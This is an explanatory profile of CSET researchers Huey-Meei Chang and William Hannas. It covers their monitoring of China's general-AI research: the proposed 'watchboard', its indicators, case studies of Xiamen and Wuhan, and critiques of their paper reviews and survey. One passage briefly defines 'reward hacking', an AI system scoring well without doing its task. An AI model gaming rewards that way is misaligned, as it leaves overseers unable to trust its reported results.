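# Huey-Meei Chang on monitoring China's pursuit of general AI

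## Who is Huey-Meei Chang, and what does she mean by general AI?

Huey-Meei Chang is the senior China science and technology specialist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. She studies Chinese artificial intelligence by reading what Chinese scientists, institutes and officials publish, mostly in Chinese. Since 2019, she has tried to work out who in China is pursuing general AI, nearly always with her colleague William Hannas. By general AI, she means broadly capable AI that works autonomously in situations its makers did not build it for.

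According to CSET's profile *Huey-Meei Chang*, she earned a degree in mathematical statistics at National Taipei University and began her career as a data analyst at the Institute of Biomedical Sciences of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. After moving to the United States, she spent twelve years training government agency staff to analyse Chinese-language documents. She joined CSET in 2019.

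Hannas is a linguist who went into intelligence. CSET's profile *William Hannas* lists a doctorate in East Asian languages, two books on Asian writing systems and a period monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA, where he became the senior expert for China open-source analysis. Open-source analysis uses publicly available information rather than intercepted messages or secret informants. Hannas (2023) told a House subcommittee, in *Managing the Dual Challenges of Chinese Technology Appropriation and China's Progress*, that his job at CSET was to work with a small team to identify threats posed by Chinese AI. The team looks at Chinese research as a possible danger to the United States and its allies, and chooses its questions accordingly.

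CSET, part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, was founded in January 2019. It studies how emerging technologies affect security and gives policymakers what it calls nonpartisan analysis. It began with AI and advanced computing and later added biotechnology.

### The publications

Chang has written little alone, so the views below belong to her and her co-authors together. Two of them recur: Daniel Chou, a data scientist at CSET, and Maximilian Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist. The main works are these:

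- September 2019: *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, by Hannas and Chang, on how China extended its older methods of acquiring foreign technology to AI. Hannas calls it CSET's inaugural report.
- September 2020: *China AI-Brain Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, on the national effort to join AI with neuroscience.
- January 2021: *China's STI Operations*, on how China gathers scientific and technical intelligence from open sources.
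- 2021: *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, a book that Hannas edited with Didi Kirsten Tatlow and to which Chang contributed.
- November 2021: *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, by Hannas and Chang, an article in the journal *PRISM*.
- July 2022: *China's Advanced AI Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, the report that sets out their idea of general AI and proposes a "watchboard", a system for checking sources regularly for signs of progress.
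- May 2023: a short study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with Chang as first author.
- July 2023: CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou, a review of 850 scientific papers.
- March 2024: a study of Chinese brain-computer interface research outside medicine.
- January 2025: *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues.
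- May 2025: *Wuhan's AI Development*.
- December 2025: *China's Embodied AI*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, on AI that learns and acts through a body or a simulated environment.

Several of the early works concern what China takes from abroad. In his testimony Hannas sorts these transfers into legal ones (buying a company, enrolling at an American university), illegal ones (theft, breach of contract) and a grey area he calls "extralegal", where nobody checks whether a law applies. The grey area includes professional associations of Chinese scientists overseas and the business parks that China subsidises for returning scholars. From 2020 the works focus more on what Chinese laboratories are trying to build themselves, but they still cover transfers. The authors regard access to foreign know-how as one reason a Chinese lag in AI might not last.

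*Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*, which Hannas and Chang edited for Routledge, combines the two lines of work. The publisher gives it a 2023 copyright, the date CSET also uses, but the e-book appeared in July 2022. Its fifteen chapters start with state plans, companies and foreign support, then cover talent, academic papers, and China's strengths and weaknesses. Later chapters cover neuroscience, biology, quantum computing, military use, influence operations, surveillance and safety. Chang and Hannas wrote four of the chapters, on foreign support, on AI and neuroscience, on future paths, and on measuring risk and monitoring development. Helen Toner of CSET wrote the chapter comparing views of AI safeguards inside and outside China.

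### China's 2017 plan

Much of this work draws on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three stages. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead in some technologies by 2025, and reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications by 2030, becoming the world's "primary AI innovation center". The State Council also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. Much of the plan is about using AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts and the armed forces.

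The opening paragraph of *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the Chinese original of the AI plan from China's State Council, includes the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势). In their 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues read this phrase strongly, reasoning that if AI can help produce better AI, whoever gets ahead first may keep widening the lead. Many people find that argument plausible, but it is their interpretation of the phrase. In the translated plan, the phrase appears among remarks about seizing the initiative in international competition, and nothing there attributes the advantage to AI improving itself.

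The call to "merge" human and artificial intelligence raises a similar translation question. The Chinese word is 混合, which the DigiChina translators render as "hybrid" or "blended". The State Council asked for research on systems with a human in the loop, on "brain-machine coordination", and on hybrid intelligence whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The ambition is in the text, though "merge" suggests a closer physical union than "hybrid" does. The interest in brains predates the plan. In their *PRISM* article, Hannas and Chang trace Chinese efforts to connect neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999, and point out that a 2006 national science plan already ranked brain science and cognition among its top priorities. AI did not appear in a ministry notification until July 2015.

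CSET's 2023 report states that the plan announced a drive for general AI and named it as a key to dominating the field. The plan's English translation supports this only weakly. It does not contain the words "artificial general intelligence". The closest phrase is "data-driven common AI data models and theories", one of several topics under the first of eight headings for basic research. "Common" is a possible translation of 通用, the word for "general" in the Chinese term for general AI, so this is probably the passage the report refers to. The State Council also wanted AI that learns autonomously and generalises well. These aims fit a search for broader capability, but the plan's main goal for 2030 is leadership in AI as a whole.

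### Why "general AI" and not "AGI"

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues refused to call the subject artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term most English speakers would use, and explained why at some length.

They object that the usual definitions of AGI measure it against people. Under these definitions, an AGI is a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can, and the proposed tests require it to pass for a person in conversation, make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or get through college. Treating human ability as one existing example of general problem-solving would do little harm, but the comparison also brings in human traits that a machine may not need, such as emotion, consciousness and morality. Developers may then try to build more than general AI requires. Analysts may overlook a powerful system because it does not resemble a mind, or ignore the research of a country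 less attached to the human model, which is the practical worry for people who monitor that country.

Chang and her co-authors use Chinese grammar to resolve what "general AI" means. The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*): 通用 means "general", 人工 "artificial" and 智能 "intelligence". In English, "artificial general intelligence" can lead readers to treat "general intelligence" as a unit, something humans have, and then imagine an artificial copy of it. In Chinese, "general" comes first and modifies "artificial intelligence", so the term means a more general kind of AI, which might be less capable than a person, about as capable, or more capable in some or all respects. They say that the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined support this reading, and that the rearranged form 人工通用智能, which is closer to the English order, is far less common.

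Word order alone doesn't prove much, and the authors partly concede this when they say China solved the problem "possibly without thinking about it". 通用人工智能 is also the standard translation of "AGI", and a Chinese scientist can use it with human-level machines in mind. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor whom Hannas and colleagues quote in their January 2025 report, talks explicitly about human-level AI. The authors' reading of how the term is actually used is better evidence, though they offer their judgement without a count. The broad term still makes sense as a working choice for people monitoring a foreign programme, because it keeps them from deciding in advance what success will look like.

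### Three areas of research

If general AI need not imitate a person, it might come about in many ways, and the 2022 report lists five that could work in principle. Engineers can write algorithms that emulate human behaviour, which the authors regard as the majority approach. They can copy the structure of a brain and expect intelligence to follow, or run something like evolution at high speed on a computer. They can also build a capable system from scratch without a human model, or join people and machines so that the pair achieves more than the person could alone. The authors admit that these categories overlap in practice, and they reduce them to three areas for their study of China.

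Mainstream machine learning, which uses a great deal of computing power to find patterns in large amounts of data, gets most of the money and attention in China, as it does elsewhere. It includes large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The authors give the example of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which the search company Baidu launched with Pengcheng Lab in 2021. It had 260 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A national laboratory led by Baidu had already announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI.

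Brain-inspired AI borrows from the structure or workings of biological brains. It includes connectomics, which maps the brain's wiring, and the more distant idea of whole-brain emulation, which would run a working copy of a brain in software. Hannas and colleagues recognise that researchers use the label loosely. Some write accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes and run them on a computer. Others write ordinary learning algorithms and notice a resemblance to the brain afterwards. Still others use the label merely because intelligence originally came from brains, a standard that almost any AI research would meet. A count of "brain-inspired" projects therefore means little without knowing which definition it uses.

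Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) let a brain and a computer exchange signals directly. Doctors use them to treat patients, but the authors care about using them to enhance healthy people's thinking. This area fits their definition of general AI least well, because general AI is supposed to work autonomously and a BCI assists a person. The authors include BCIs because they count enhanced human intelligence as part of AI's future, and because Chinese planners and scientists group the two subjects together.

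They say most Chinese AI scientists support the threefold division and trace it to state documents from 2016 onward. But the division is selective, since the 2017 plan's eight headings for basic theory include swarm intelligence, in which many simple agents or people solve problems jointly, and quantum computing for AI, neither of which has its own area. The authors acknowledge that they may have missed a transformative project in some provincial laboratory.

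### A definition that moves

The authors defined general AI carefully in 2022, but over the next three years their definitions gradually moved back toward the human standard they had objected to.

| Date | Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Hannas and colleagues | General AI | Broadly capable and autonomous in new circumstances; may be below, at or above human level |
| July 2023 | CSET | AGI, general AI | Broadly capable AI, with human cognitive skills as the main guide to what counts |
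| September 2023 | Hannas, speaking alone | AGI | Software that can replicate or exceed what humans do in all or most fields |
| January 2025 | Hannas and colleagues | General artificial intelligence (GAI) | AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks |
| December 2025 | Hannas and colleagues | AGI | A hypothetical state in which AI has the same cognitive abilities as a human |

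In 2022 the authors wrote that "AGI" had lost its operative value. By December 2025 the term was in the subtitle of their report, and the introduction gives the human-level definition without mentioning their earlier objection. One likely reason is that the rest of the world had settled on the term. After ChatGPT, a report on Chinese "general AI" that avoided "AGI" would have puzzled the officials it was meant for.

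The Chinese term stayed the same while the English translation changed, which can mislead readers. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore the development of 通用人工智能 by multiple paths. Both 2025 reports quote this remark, but the January report translates the term as "GAI" and the December report as "AGI". A reader who knew the 2022 definition would take the December version to mean that Wu had committed China to matching the human mind, though the Chinese term could equally mean AI that does more things well.

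The same slippage affects the use of older evidence. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that earlier reviews of the technical literature had determined that China is pursuing GAI by several means. In that report, GAI means matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills, but the earlier reviews used looser definitions and gathered papers on component abilities such as reasoning, memory and learning from a few examples. A paper on learning from a few examples is fair evidence that its authors want more flexible AI, but weak evidence that they, or the agency that funded them, are trying to build AI that equals a human being.

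Some scientists' statements about their own aims are better evidence for the stronger goal. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, calls general AI the "original intention and ultimate goal" of the field and criticizes LLMs as a dead end for emulating human-level cognition. Unlike a count of papers, such statements can support a claim about human-level ambition, but they reflect the aims of the speaker and perhaps the institute, and only loosely those of the country.

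## How do Chang and Hannas monitor Chinese AI research, and why?

Chang and her co-authors proposed the watchboard to continuously collect statements like Zhu's and compare them with papers, grants and hiring. The idea comes from military intelligence, where analysts practise "indications and warning". They list the steps an adversary would have to take before an attack, then regularly check for signs of them.

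### Why watch China?

Hannas and colleagues begin their 2022 case for monitoring Chinese AI by conceding that many countries, including the United States, could build AI that poses catastrophic risks. They also concede that, judging by motive, China is no more likely than half a dozen other countries to use it against the United States and its allies.

Chang and Hannas still think China deserves special attention, mainly because it has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify watching for even a small chance that someone in China will create or stumble on a decisive advantage. They also expect little warning from Beijing, citing its slow response to requests for information about COVID-19, and think it is unlikely to let outsiders inspect its AI facilities. They also worry about China's use of AI for political repression and its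 ability to export the tools.

The opposite danger is overreaction. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Hannas and colleagues fear that well-meaning officials will take China's proclamations at face value and back a crash programme that starts an unnecessary arms race. They say this has nearly happened in AI at least once, but their only source is a private communication from Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, so readers cannot check it. Even without that episode, someone who thinks the Chinese threat is exaggerated has as much reason to want accurate information as someone who thinks it is neglected.

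CSET's 2023 report applied the same reasoning to secrecy. If a country restricts access to its scientific journals, its rivals have to guess, and they may take countermeasures against threats that don't exist. They may also send spies to get what they could once read in the journals, which leads the country to hide more research.

Chang and Hannas have two further reasons for monitoring, which are in tension. American officials could use good data to find where to cooperate with China, on AI safety or on shared problems such as climate change. The data would also reveal transfers of foreign technology, which Chang and Hannas want to report to the authorities for legal action. The same scientist could appear in the database as a possible partner in safety talks and as a lead for investigators, and a scientist who knew that might be less willing to talk.

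Chang and Hannas would like to monitor advanced AI everywhere, but they say American intelligence agencies have been reluctant to build programmes that track foreign technology through open sources. They start with China partly because monitoring one country is affordable and China is the most likely to attract funding.

### China's own network

China already monitors American science in this way. CSET's paper *China's STI Operations* traces the Chinese system for "science and technology intelligence" (STI) to statutes of 1958. The system supported the development of China's nuclear weapons and now employs an estimated 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. They work in separate but connected organisations at every level of government, and their field has more than a dozen professional journals. Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies use them mainly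 to support secret reporting.

The authors suggest that language may explain part of this difference, since the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information". The figure of 100,000 may therefore include people whom Americans would call librarians or information specialists. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that the Chinese effort exceeds the American one by two or three orders of magnitude. If they meant staff, the United States would have between 100 and 1,000 people doing comparable work, but they give no American count.

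The two countries would also use such a system differently. Chang and Hannas describe the Chinese network more as a siphon for technology worth acquiring than as an early-warning system. Even so, CSET's *The US Could Learn Something from China's Spy Tactics* quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Hannas called gathering open-source material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort to collect the world's science.

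### How the watchboard works

Chang and Hannas began with a list of about 30 Chinese institutions. They added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese journals. They confirmed the institute scientists' affiliations from their email addresses. They entered this information in spreadsheets designed to feed a relational database, which stores people and organisations as linked records. An analyst can then look up who has published with whom, or draw a network of co-authors.

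Someone has to work out which records refer to the same person or institution before the links mean anything. Chinese names make this unusually hard. In Chinese journals, authors write their names in characters, and about 7,000 characters are in common use. English-language journals use pinyin, the official alphabetic spelling, and usually leave out the tones. Mandarin has only about 1,280 distinct syllables with tones and about a third as many without, so dozens of characters can share a spelling such as "yi" or "shi". Many journals also shorten the given name to an initial, even though the given name carries most of the identifying information because surnames come from a pool of about 200 characters.

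An analyst who reads only English often cannot tell whether ten papers are the work of one scientist or several. The name 朱松纯 identifies Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but "Zhu, S." could be any number of people. In their 2023 study, Chang and Hannas could not find the characters for 30 per cent of the first authors' pinyin names in English-language publications, even though Hannas has written a book on the problem. Hannas and colleagues also say that most of the valuable material is available only in Chinese, and they consider it a myth that anyone can track Chinese technology without reading the language.

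With the database in place, the authors run Chinese and English keywords at intervals through three collections:

- their own database;
- the CSET merged corpus, which combines scholarly records from international databases and from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the large Chinese database of academic journals;
- the internet, including feeds from Google News and LexisNexis, which they use to plot how often a keyword appears in the news over time.

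Software removes duplicates and sends alerts. A person then decides whether an alert matters and whether to add anything to the database. Chang and Hannas reject the idea that "data science" could do all this from fixed assumptions, calling it a fantasy of people who have never struggled with "dirty" data.

In July 2022 the system was still a pilot. Chang and Hannas had a database and the beginnings of a news monitor, but they said full operation would require a stable owner, funding, better software and benchmarks from experts. A year later they still described the watchboard as "proposed".

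### What counts as a sign?

Analysts have ready-made lists of indicators for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. None existed for general AI, so Hannas and colleagues drew up their own from their reading. Sorted by kind, some of the entries are:

| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Money and equipment | Larger budgets, new buildings, concentrations of computing power |
| People | Arrival of foreign or returning specialists, known researchers gathering in one place, important researchers "disappearing" |
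| Statements | Declared intentions, seminars on AGI, claims to have passed the Turing test |
| Research topics | Reuse of learned skills on new tasks, artificial environments for learning, whole-brain emulation, AI safety and control |
| Indirect signs | More breeding of primates for research, hacks of large data holdings, a spike in articles that define "intelligence" |

The authors tried the approach on two places. They call one a success and the other a failure.

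### Xiamen: a programme that may have returned

In 2021 Hannas and colleagues looked for signs that Xiamen University had revived its "artificial brain" project. The project, under the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis, had ended around 2010, and Seth Baum, who surveys AGI projects worldwide, dropped it from his list in 2017.

They found a reinvigorated Institute of Artificial Intelligence with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had said that the key to AGI was to stop AI from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. The institute and Tencent, the internet company, had jointly announced that combining text, images and other kinds of data would lead to AGI. Ben Goertzel, a prominent AGI researcher, was a visiting professor, and five members of de Garis's team of about 20 still had posts at the university. Chang and Hannas also counted papers Xiamen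 researchers had written with organisations known to be interested in general AI: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) and 11 with Alibaba.

They concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research, "if it ever left it". They admitted they had not found a "hot" programme, but said this was probably "a distinction without a difference".

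That conclusion gives the method too much credit. If failing to find a programme makes no difference, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the idea. The statements about AGI are real evidence of interest. The co-authored papers are much weaker evidence, and the authors say they show only that collaboration networks exist. Tencent and Huawei work with many universities on many subjects, and without figures for similar universities nobody can tell whether 93 papers is a lot. Xiamen published few papers on AGI itself; the scale on the chart of its AGI-themed papers stops at 16 a year.

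### Wuhan: a centre they missed

Hannas and colleagues' account of Wuhan, which they revisited in a May 2025 report, is more instructive because they explain how they went wrong. In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened there, and the same month CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Hannas and colleagues missed the opening and noticed the city's importance only later.

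In 2020, Chang and Hannas compiled grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. They counted 69 grants for 2018, worth about $118,000 each on average, and 49 for 2019, worth slightly less. They left two grants out of the totals because they were unusually large. One gave Luo Qingming about $10.2 million for a system to map whole brains, more than the 69 grants of 2018 combined. The other gave Li Pengcheng $2.8 million for imaging the brain's connections. Both men worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

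Removing an outlier is a mistake in a warning system meant to detect unusual payments, though it is reasonable when the aim is a typical figure. The authors had the data they needed and discarded it, so better data would not have fixed this mistake.

They also point to a ranking they compiled in mid-2021 of Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers in CNKI journals. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second for 2020 with 1,249 papers, and two other Wuhan universities made the top 20. They say they should have found this in their earlier research.

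I'm less sure that it was a clue.

It had ranked first in 2015, so it was hardly emerging, and the table counts all AI papers, including routine applications. Over the same five years, Renmin University in Beijing rose from 80th to 7th and Beijing Normal University from 46th to 11th. A monitoring system designed to detect rising output would have flagged both of them before Wuhan. Signs look clearer once the outcome is known, and the authors did not count how many similar signs elsewhere led to nothing.

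### Would it work as an alarm?

Hannas and colleagues mention "tuning" the system to flag data that meet thresholds, but they give no thresholds, such as how large a budget increase or how many new specialists should trigger an alert. They also give no rates for missed events or false alarms. Many of the indicators, such as bigger budgets and better chips, would appear in any country with a growing AI industry.

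The indicators include both public statements about general AI and the disappearance of researchers or lines of research. Silence can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred a secret American bomb project from the absence of papers on nuclear fission, but he had noticed a specific gap in a field where researchers had been publishing heavily. Without a comparable baseline, an analyst can read both public statements and silence as signs of progress.

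Safety research raises the same difficulty. It is one of the indicators, and so is "reward hacking", which normally means that an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its task. In an endnote, Chang and Hannas use the term differently, to mean that China joins international safety projects to build trust and encourage monitors to look away. An analyst who accepts this could treat cooperation on safety as a warning sign, although the watchboard is supposed partly to make such cooperation possible.

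The list of roughly 150 bilingual keywords has more practical faults. "Parameter" would match a huge number of technical papers. "Architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, appears as 建筑搜索, which uses the word for buildings. The list also includes "relative strength index", a measure from share trading, apparently because it has the same initials as recursive self-improvement. The list came out four months before ChatGPT and has no entry for large language models or for 大模型 ("large models"), the usual Chinese term, although the report describes several such models elsewhere as steps toward general AI.

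Chang and her coauthors anticipate much of this criticism. They call the lists a first attempt, invite experts to improve them, and say they are still looking for a balance between too broad and too narrow. They write that there is no precedent for measuring progress toward general AI, since nobody agrees on what it is. At this stage, they wanted to find out who in China was taking what steps. The 2023 report adds that countries do not publish all their strategic research, and that its selection of papers relied on expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce.

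This is a fair defence of the lists as a guide for experienced analysts, but the watchboard is still untested as a warning system. Researchers could test it by fixing the indicators in advance, applying them to several dozen universities, and comparing the results with the judgement of experts who have not seen the scores.

### What they ask for

In 2021 Chang and Hannas recommended a "National S&T Analysis Center" inside the American government. By 2022 they had found that officials agreed in principle but could not say who should run it. No intelligence agency was suited to the job, nobody wanted to create a new organisation, and joint task forces seldom lasted. So they proposed starting with a team of eleven. Six would be Chinese linguists, working as collectors, analysts and quality controllers. The others would be a database manager, a software engineer, an editor and designer, a project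 manager and a liaison to outside experts. Chang and Hannas preferred an unclassified setting, and they offered to share their methods with any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to take on the work.

The 850 papers covered in the 2023 report were chosen largely by hand, and the report said this could not continue without automation and institutional support. It again called for a professional staff, drawn from government, universities and policy institutes, to monitor breakthrough technologies in all countries.

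As of late 2026 there is no public sign that the United States has created one, though Congress has considered related measures. The South China Morning Post's *Bill to set up US research centre translating open-source China materials* describes a bipartisan plan for an Open Translation Centre, which would publish English translations and train linguists. A version of that bill dates from 2021. Later, the House put major reforms of open-source intelligence into its intelligence bill for fiscal 2026. Former officials and companies that sell such analysis urged Congress to keep the reforms, Defense One (2025) reported. The final law left them out, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), but it does include sections on a mission manager for China and on an intelligence estimate of Chinese biotechnology (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

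The House Intelligence Committee (2026) tried again in July with its bill for fiscal 2027, which its chairman, Rick Crawford, said had a strong focus on the global AI race. The bill would require the director of national intelligence to tell Congress how much agencies spend on open-source work and how many people do it. That would supply the American figure missing from Chang and Hannas's comparison with China, but counting staff falls far short of building a centre. The Senate committee's version, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, would set up a task force to watch for signs of Chinese military aggression toward Taiwan, which is the traditional use of indications and warning.

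Two other initiatives deal with AI more directly. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force plans outreach to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, 2026), which is different work from reading Chinese research. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models in use across the American economy. Its recommendations include finding out where those models are running. Chang and her colleagues want to learn about such systems years earlier, while they are still being researched.

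Their other recommendations concern relations with China. In 2023 they welcomed contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI, most of whom have worked or will work abroad, and suggested using these ties to discuss safety. They also urged both countries to keep their research visible to each other, partly because open publication helps expose poor or fraudulent work.

Chang and Hannas wrote that an unrestrained AI race is risky, but so are limits that one country adopts alone and agreements that nobody can verify. They gave the example of spring 2023, when many Western experts were calling for a pause in AI research while Xi Jinping's Politburo was stressing the importance of developing general AI.

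Chang and Hannas do not say what kind of agreement they would trust. They expect China to refuse inspections, so other countries would have to check its compliance from outside. A watchboard could help if Chinese laboratories published their work or hired openly for it. It would be much less useful against a laboratory that secretly trained a powerful model.

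## What do the Chinese papers show, and how strong is the evidence?

The watchboard remained a proposal, but Chang and her co-authors did much of its work by hand. Between 2020 and 2024 they published three studies of Chinese scientific papers, along with a list of Chinese institutions. They wanted to know whether the scientists who talk about general AI are also doing research that could lead to it.

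### Brain-inspired AI, 2010 to 2019

For the 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues searched the Chinese-language journals in CNKI for keywords about AI and the brain. The search returned about 22,000 papers, which they narrowed, partly by hand, to those that dealt with the subject directly. Of these, 561 were on brain-inspired AI. They sorted those papers' 2,191 keywords into ten research problems, such as planning, episodic memory (recall of particular events) and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). They dropped papers whose keywords were too generic to sort, which left 352.

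Hannas and colleagues concluded that Chinese scientists were addressing the hard problems of the field, or at least appreciated them. The weaker claim is safer, because keywords show what a paper is about but not whether the research made progress. The search was also likely to find papers on one of the ten problems, neuromorphic computing, which uses chips that imitate neurons, because the original search terms included "neuromorphic architecture" and "neural network chip".

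The yearly number of papers on brain-inspired AI rose from 8 in 2010 to 58 in 2015, then jumped to 102 in 2016, the year China approved its national Brain Project. It fell to 80 in 2017 and reached 112 in 2019. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who appraised the research for the study, gives a reason to be cautious about the jump. Many new institutes opened in 2016, and she writes that the more provincial ones happily took the extra money and continued their existing work. She also saw a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, with a real interest in the subject.

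Hannas and colleagues rated China's chance of reaching AGI soon as low and found no sign of a breakthrough in the literature.

### What 49 researchers thought

The 2020 study also included a survey, in which 74 per cent of the Chinese researchers who replied said brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, meaning intelligence equal to a human's or better. The figure was 83 per cent among specialists in brain-inspired AI and 64 per cent among other AI and neuroscience researchers.

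Hannas and colleagues contacted nearly 850 people and received 49 complete replies, a response rate of 5.8 per cent. The percentages represent 20 of 24 specialists and 16 of 25 generalists saying yes, so the gap between the groups is about four respondents. Even a random sample of 49 would have a margin of error of about 12 points on the overall figure. This sample was not random, since people who find brain-inspired AI promising have more reason to finish a 42-question survey about it. The survey also ran at a bad time, from January to early March 2020, across the Chinese New Year holiday and the first outbreak of COVID-19.

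The authors call the survey exploratory and report the response rate alongside the method. Hannas and Chang repeated the 74 and 83 per cent figures in *PRISM* the following year without that context or the sample size. They did mention in an endnote that specialists expected AGI to take more than ten years. In the 2020 study, 63 per cent of the respondents who expected AGI at all thought it would take that long.

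The same 49 people are the source of a claim that matters more for policy. Hannas and colleagues wrote that Chinese scientists agree almost unanimously (96 per cent) that international agreements are needed to keep advanced AI safe, and they based a recommendation on this. The replies show that American officials could find Chinese scientists willing to discuss safety, but not how common support for such agreements is among Chinese scientists.

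### Thirty institutions

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues looked at organisations instead of papers, listing ten for each of their three areas: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces together with brain-like chips. CASIA, the automation institute, is on two of the lists, so there are 29 organisations. They were chosen by standing, accomplishments, published research and declared aims, using Chinese internet sources the team judged reliable. The team did not claim the lists were complete.

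Some entries are included because of plain statements of intent. A Tencent team called its game-playing program "a seed" for general AI. The head of a laboratory at Alibaba's research academy wanted to bring its largest model close to human level as a step toward general AI. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, had opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley.

Other entries fit less well under the authors' heading of "major Chinese entities pursuing general AI". They include a centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai that aims to treat depression with brain implants, and a state laboratory that studies learning and decision-making in fruit flies and monkeys. This research might one day help someone build general AI, but the entries give little sign that the researchers have that goal.

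### How 500 papers became 850

The largest of the studies came out in July 2023. In it, CSET researchers looked for papers on the abilities that a general AI would need. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Write Chinese and English search terms that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and through collections of academic papers.
3. Have experts pick out the relevant papers.
4. Use details of those papers, such as authors, laboratories and funding codes, to search again.
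5. Combine the results and work out which names belong to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess the content.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is going.

The second search is there because keywords alone miss a lot. According to the authors, it can double the number of papers.

They sorted the abilities, and the technologies that might supply them, into twelve categories:

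| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Affective computing | Artificial emotion; reading feelings from faces, gestures and text |
| Applications | Systems with a person in the loop, including BCIs |
| Awareness | Self-consciousness, empathy, moral reasoning |
| Brain-inspired AI | Models of cognition that go beyond perception |
| Embodiment | Robots and navigation |
| Generative AI | Language and image models |
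| Hardware | Brain-like chips and artificial neurons |
| Memory | Recall by association or of past events |
| Pattern recognition learning | Learning by imitation, from few examples, or across tasks |
| Perception | Vision and attention |
| Reinforcement learning and imagination | Planning, creativity, games, learning from rewards |
| Sensemaking | Reasoning, cause and effect, common sense |

The first search found about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022, a period chosen to cover work published after the 2017 AI plan. The authors excluded pure neuroscience and set most brain-computer interface papers aside for a separate study. They kept machine-learning papers that aimed at human-like abilities, even if the research did not draw on the brain. In an endnote, they defend including these papers with Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice.

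They then lacked the time to look up every author's other work, so they scored the papers to decide whose to search for. A paper earned 2 points if a subject expert approved it, and 1 point for each of the following: a journal in the top half of the rankings, funding from a national body, citations in the top half, and downloads in the top half. Citations and downloads were adjusted for the paper's age. Papers with 3 points or more qualified.

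A paper that the expert liked therefore needed to pass only one of the four other tests, three of which only required it to be in the top half. A paper that the expert passed over needed to pass three of the four, so a state-funded paper in a good journal with many citations would qualify with 3 points, whatever the expert thought of it. About a third of the papers qualified, and searches for their authors' names found about 130 more. After removals, the total was 506.

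The score steered the search toward people who were already well funded and widely read, and who tend to work at large, famous institutions. It did not determine which papers entered the final collection, and it was not a measure of quality.

The authors expanded the set from 506 to 850 papers by following up leading scientists named in earlier CSET work, CNKI's lists of related papers, funding codes and the websites of AI institutes. They also added papers in English, which was the hardest part because names spelled in pinyin are ambiguous. The 30 per cent of first authors whom they could not match to Chinese characters come from these papers. Without the characters, one scientist can be counted as two, or two as one, so the totals for people are less exact than the totals for papers.

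### What the 850 papers can support

The authors found papers in all twelve categories and concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI "are genuine". Another 61 papers discussed AGI as a goal without tackling any particular problem. More than 2,000 people wrote or co-wrote the 850 papers.

The collection includes several hundred papers on reasoning, memory and learning from few examples, which is convincing evidence that China is doing research on general AI and not only talking about it. But this was easy to show, because China publishes an enormous number of AI papers and Chang and the other authors searched for each category by name. The same search would probably find papers in all twelve categories for the United States or Britain.

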